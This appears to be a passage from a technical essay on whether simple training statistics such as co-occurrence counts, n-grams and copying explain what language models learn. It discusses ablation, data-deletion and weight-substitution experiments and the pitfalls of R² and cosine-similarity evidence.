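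The test used 100 common nouns, with ten contexts for each. In one context, the scene says that a child asked for a new book, and the child then says "I love this". The researchers compared the probability that the next spoken word is "book" in this scene with its probability when the scene mentions one of the other 99 nouns, such as "toy", instead. If the probability is 0.2 with the matching scene and 0.05 with the others, the grounding gain is ln(0.2/0.05), or about 1.39.

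They then tested whether simple co-occurrence could account for the gain. For each noun, they counted the 512-token stretches of training text that contained both of its tokens. At each of 33 points in training, they fitted a straight line that predicted each noun's gain from the logarithm of its count. R² is the share of the variation in gain between nouns that the line accounts for.

In transformers and Mamba-2, R² rose sharply early in training, peaked and then fell, while the average gain kept growing. The pattern was the same across five random seeds and in dialogues about images. In an LSTM, R² kept rising but the gain hardly grew, so a close fit to co-occurrence doesn't mean a network has learned to use the scene.

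The falling R² suggests that later learning depended on more than these counts, but doesn't prove it. R² measures how well the counts account for differences in gain between nouns, and those differences can disappear once a network has learned all the nouns. Suppose three nouns have log counts of 1, 2 and 3. If their gains are 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3, R² is 1. If the gains later reach 2.0, 2.3 and 2.1, R² is only 0.11, although the network may have needed the co-occurrences to learn all three. A more detailed statistic than the number of shared stretches might also fit the later gains.

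Wu and colleagues found firmer evidence of a late change by testing the network's interior. In a 12-layer transformer, they looked for attention heads that carry information from the noun in the scene to the position just before the spoken noun. They found almost none at step 500 and about seven per context at step 20,000. Switching these heads off at step 20,000 raised the average loss on the spoken noun from 4.77 to 5.62, while switching off the same number of random heads gave a loss of 4.76. At step 5,000, the same test raised the loss by only 0.13. The network had developed a way to look up the relevant object in its context, which a table of counts doesn't have by itself.

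### Deleting the statistic

If a model computed from S scores well on fresh test data, then S is enough for that test. But a match with a trained model doesn't show that the trained model depends on S. To find that out, researchers can remove S from the training data and train again.

*Rewriting History* (Nadkarni, Elazar and colleagues, 2025) did this for facts such as "Paris is the capital of France". The study took facts that OLMo 2 had first learned during a particular stretch of training and replaced every document in that stretch that contained both names (0.5 to 4.7% of the documents). After retraining, accuracy on these facts was lower, but still 31 to 67 points above always guessing the most common answer. When the study replaced every document that contained either name, up to 44% of the total, the model didn't learn the facts at all. Co-occurrence within a document evidently helps,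 but something else in documents about Paris or France helps too. However, the study changed only one stretch of the data, so the model could still have learned from co-occurrences it had seen earlier.

Researchers can also remove S from the loss instead of the text. During training, transformers develop induction heads, which find an earlier occurrence of the current token and copy the token that followed it. In-context learning improves at about the same time, so earlier researchers suspected that induction heads led to in-context learning in general. In *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying*, Şahin, Feucht and colleagues (2025) trained a model with 1 billion weights using a loss that excluded every token such copying could predict, 32% of the total.

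After 5,000 steps, the model could continue a repeated random sequence 13.3% of the time, compared with 93.7% for an ordinary model. A model whose loss ignored the same number of random tokens scored 93.5%, so the drop came from which tokens were ignored. But at the end of training, the first model averaged 19.5% accuracy on 34 tasks that require more than copying, such as naming Egypt's capital after seeing other countries and their capitals. The ordinary model averaged 20.6%. When the examples never contained the correct answer, the first model did better, by 22.1% to 15.1%. The ability to copy and the ability to do these tasks normally appear together, but the second doesn't seem to need much of the first. The main comparison used only one training run of each kind, though a larger pair of models gave similar results.

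If an ability survives when the statistic S is deleted from the training data, a model can learn it without S, but a model trained on the complete data may still use S. *Shortcuts or Memorisation?* (2026) cites an experiment in which the language model RoBERTa learned to judge whether one sentence follows from another from training examples with all the nouns deleted. It still reached 85.8% on ordinary sentences, but this gives no reason to think a normally trained RoBERTa ignores nouns. In *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, the circle of months survived the deletion of direct co-occurrences between months because other words carry the same seasonal information. When several statistics overlap, the effect of deleting one tends to understate its role.

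### Scaling curves and substituted weights

A match may also suggest that training adds little beyond S on some task. One score is poor evidence for this, because two learning curves can cross. Suppose a computed model and a trained model both have an error of 20% with n = 10,000 examples. If the computed model's error falls as n^(−0.2) and the trained model's as n^(−0.4), their errors with a million examples are 8.0% and 3.2%. Supporting the claim therefore requires showing that the curves stay close together as the data, compute or context length grows.

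Published curves usually separate at some point. In Das and colleagues' experiments, the curves for n-gram counts and transformers separated when the context grew longer. Magnusson and colleagues' curves for COUNT show something slightly different, which is how much compute the counts save when a network still has to be trained.

A third conclusion is that S predicts a particular weight matrix. High similarity between the computed and trained matrices supports this, but the small part that the formula misses may be important. Suppose a trained node has the weights (10, 0.1) and the formula gives (10, 0). Their cosine similarity is 0.99995. But if the first input is the same for every example, all the variation in the node's output comes from the 0.1 weight, which the formula sets to 0.

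The direct test is to replace one trained matrix with the computed one, leave the rest of the network unchanged and measure the loss. Substituting a random matrix of the same size, and then a suitably aligned matrix from a second training run, would show what counts as a large or small change in loss. Im and colleagues ran the reverse, a removal test, but nobody seems to have reported the replacement test for a language model.

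Tests on image networks come closer. Thiry and colleagues' patches could replace the trained filters in a network with one hidden layer, but Guth and colleagues still needed covariances from trained weights to redraw layers. Researchers already routinely substitute computed word vectors for trained ones.

### What the formula leaves open

Even a match in weights doesn't explain why gradient descent reaches those weights when many others would give the same loss. For word vectors, the explanation comes from the equations of training, in which the leading eigenvectors grow fastest. The formula for the final vectors would be the same if training had reached them in some other way.

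Gradient descent also doesn't need anyone to specify S. Much the same procedure picks up co-occurrences in text, covariances in images and the relevant bits of a parity function. This is partly because the first gradient is itself a data statistic, and the loss, architecture and starting weights determine which one. In a linear layer that starts near zero, for example, the first gradient is close to the Hebbian sum of inputs times targets. Later steps replace the targets with the remaining errors, so the statistic keeps changing. A formula with a fixed S can't adapt like this, although a recursive feature machine can.

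These changing statistics may help explain why simple formulas fit best early in training, and why the language models that Michaelov and colleagues tested moved away from short n-grams. According to *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining* (2025), earlier studies found that induction heads appear after a model has learned 2-gram statistics. The model then starts to use patterns in its input as well as those it learned from the training data.

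Şahin and colleagues' experiment gives a rough idea of how much this matters. At step 5,000, the ordinary model had a loss of 2.67 on new text, and the model trained without the copying signal had a loss of 3.76. The difference probably overstates the value of copying, because the altered training also seems to have discouraged the model from repeating itself. Still, the difference is a large part of what the ordinary model had learned by then, and a fixed table of counts couldn't provide the benefit of copying for a name or phrase that first appears in the text being read.
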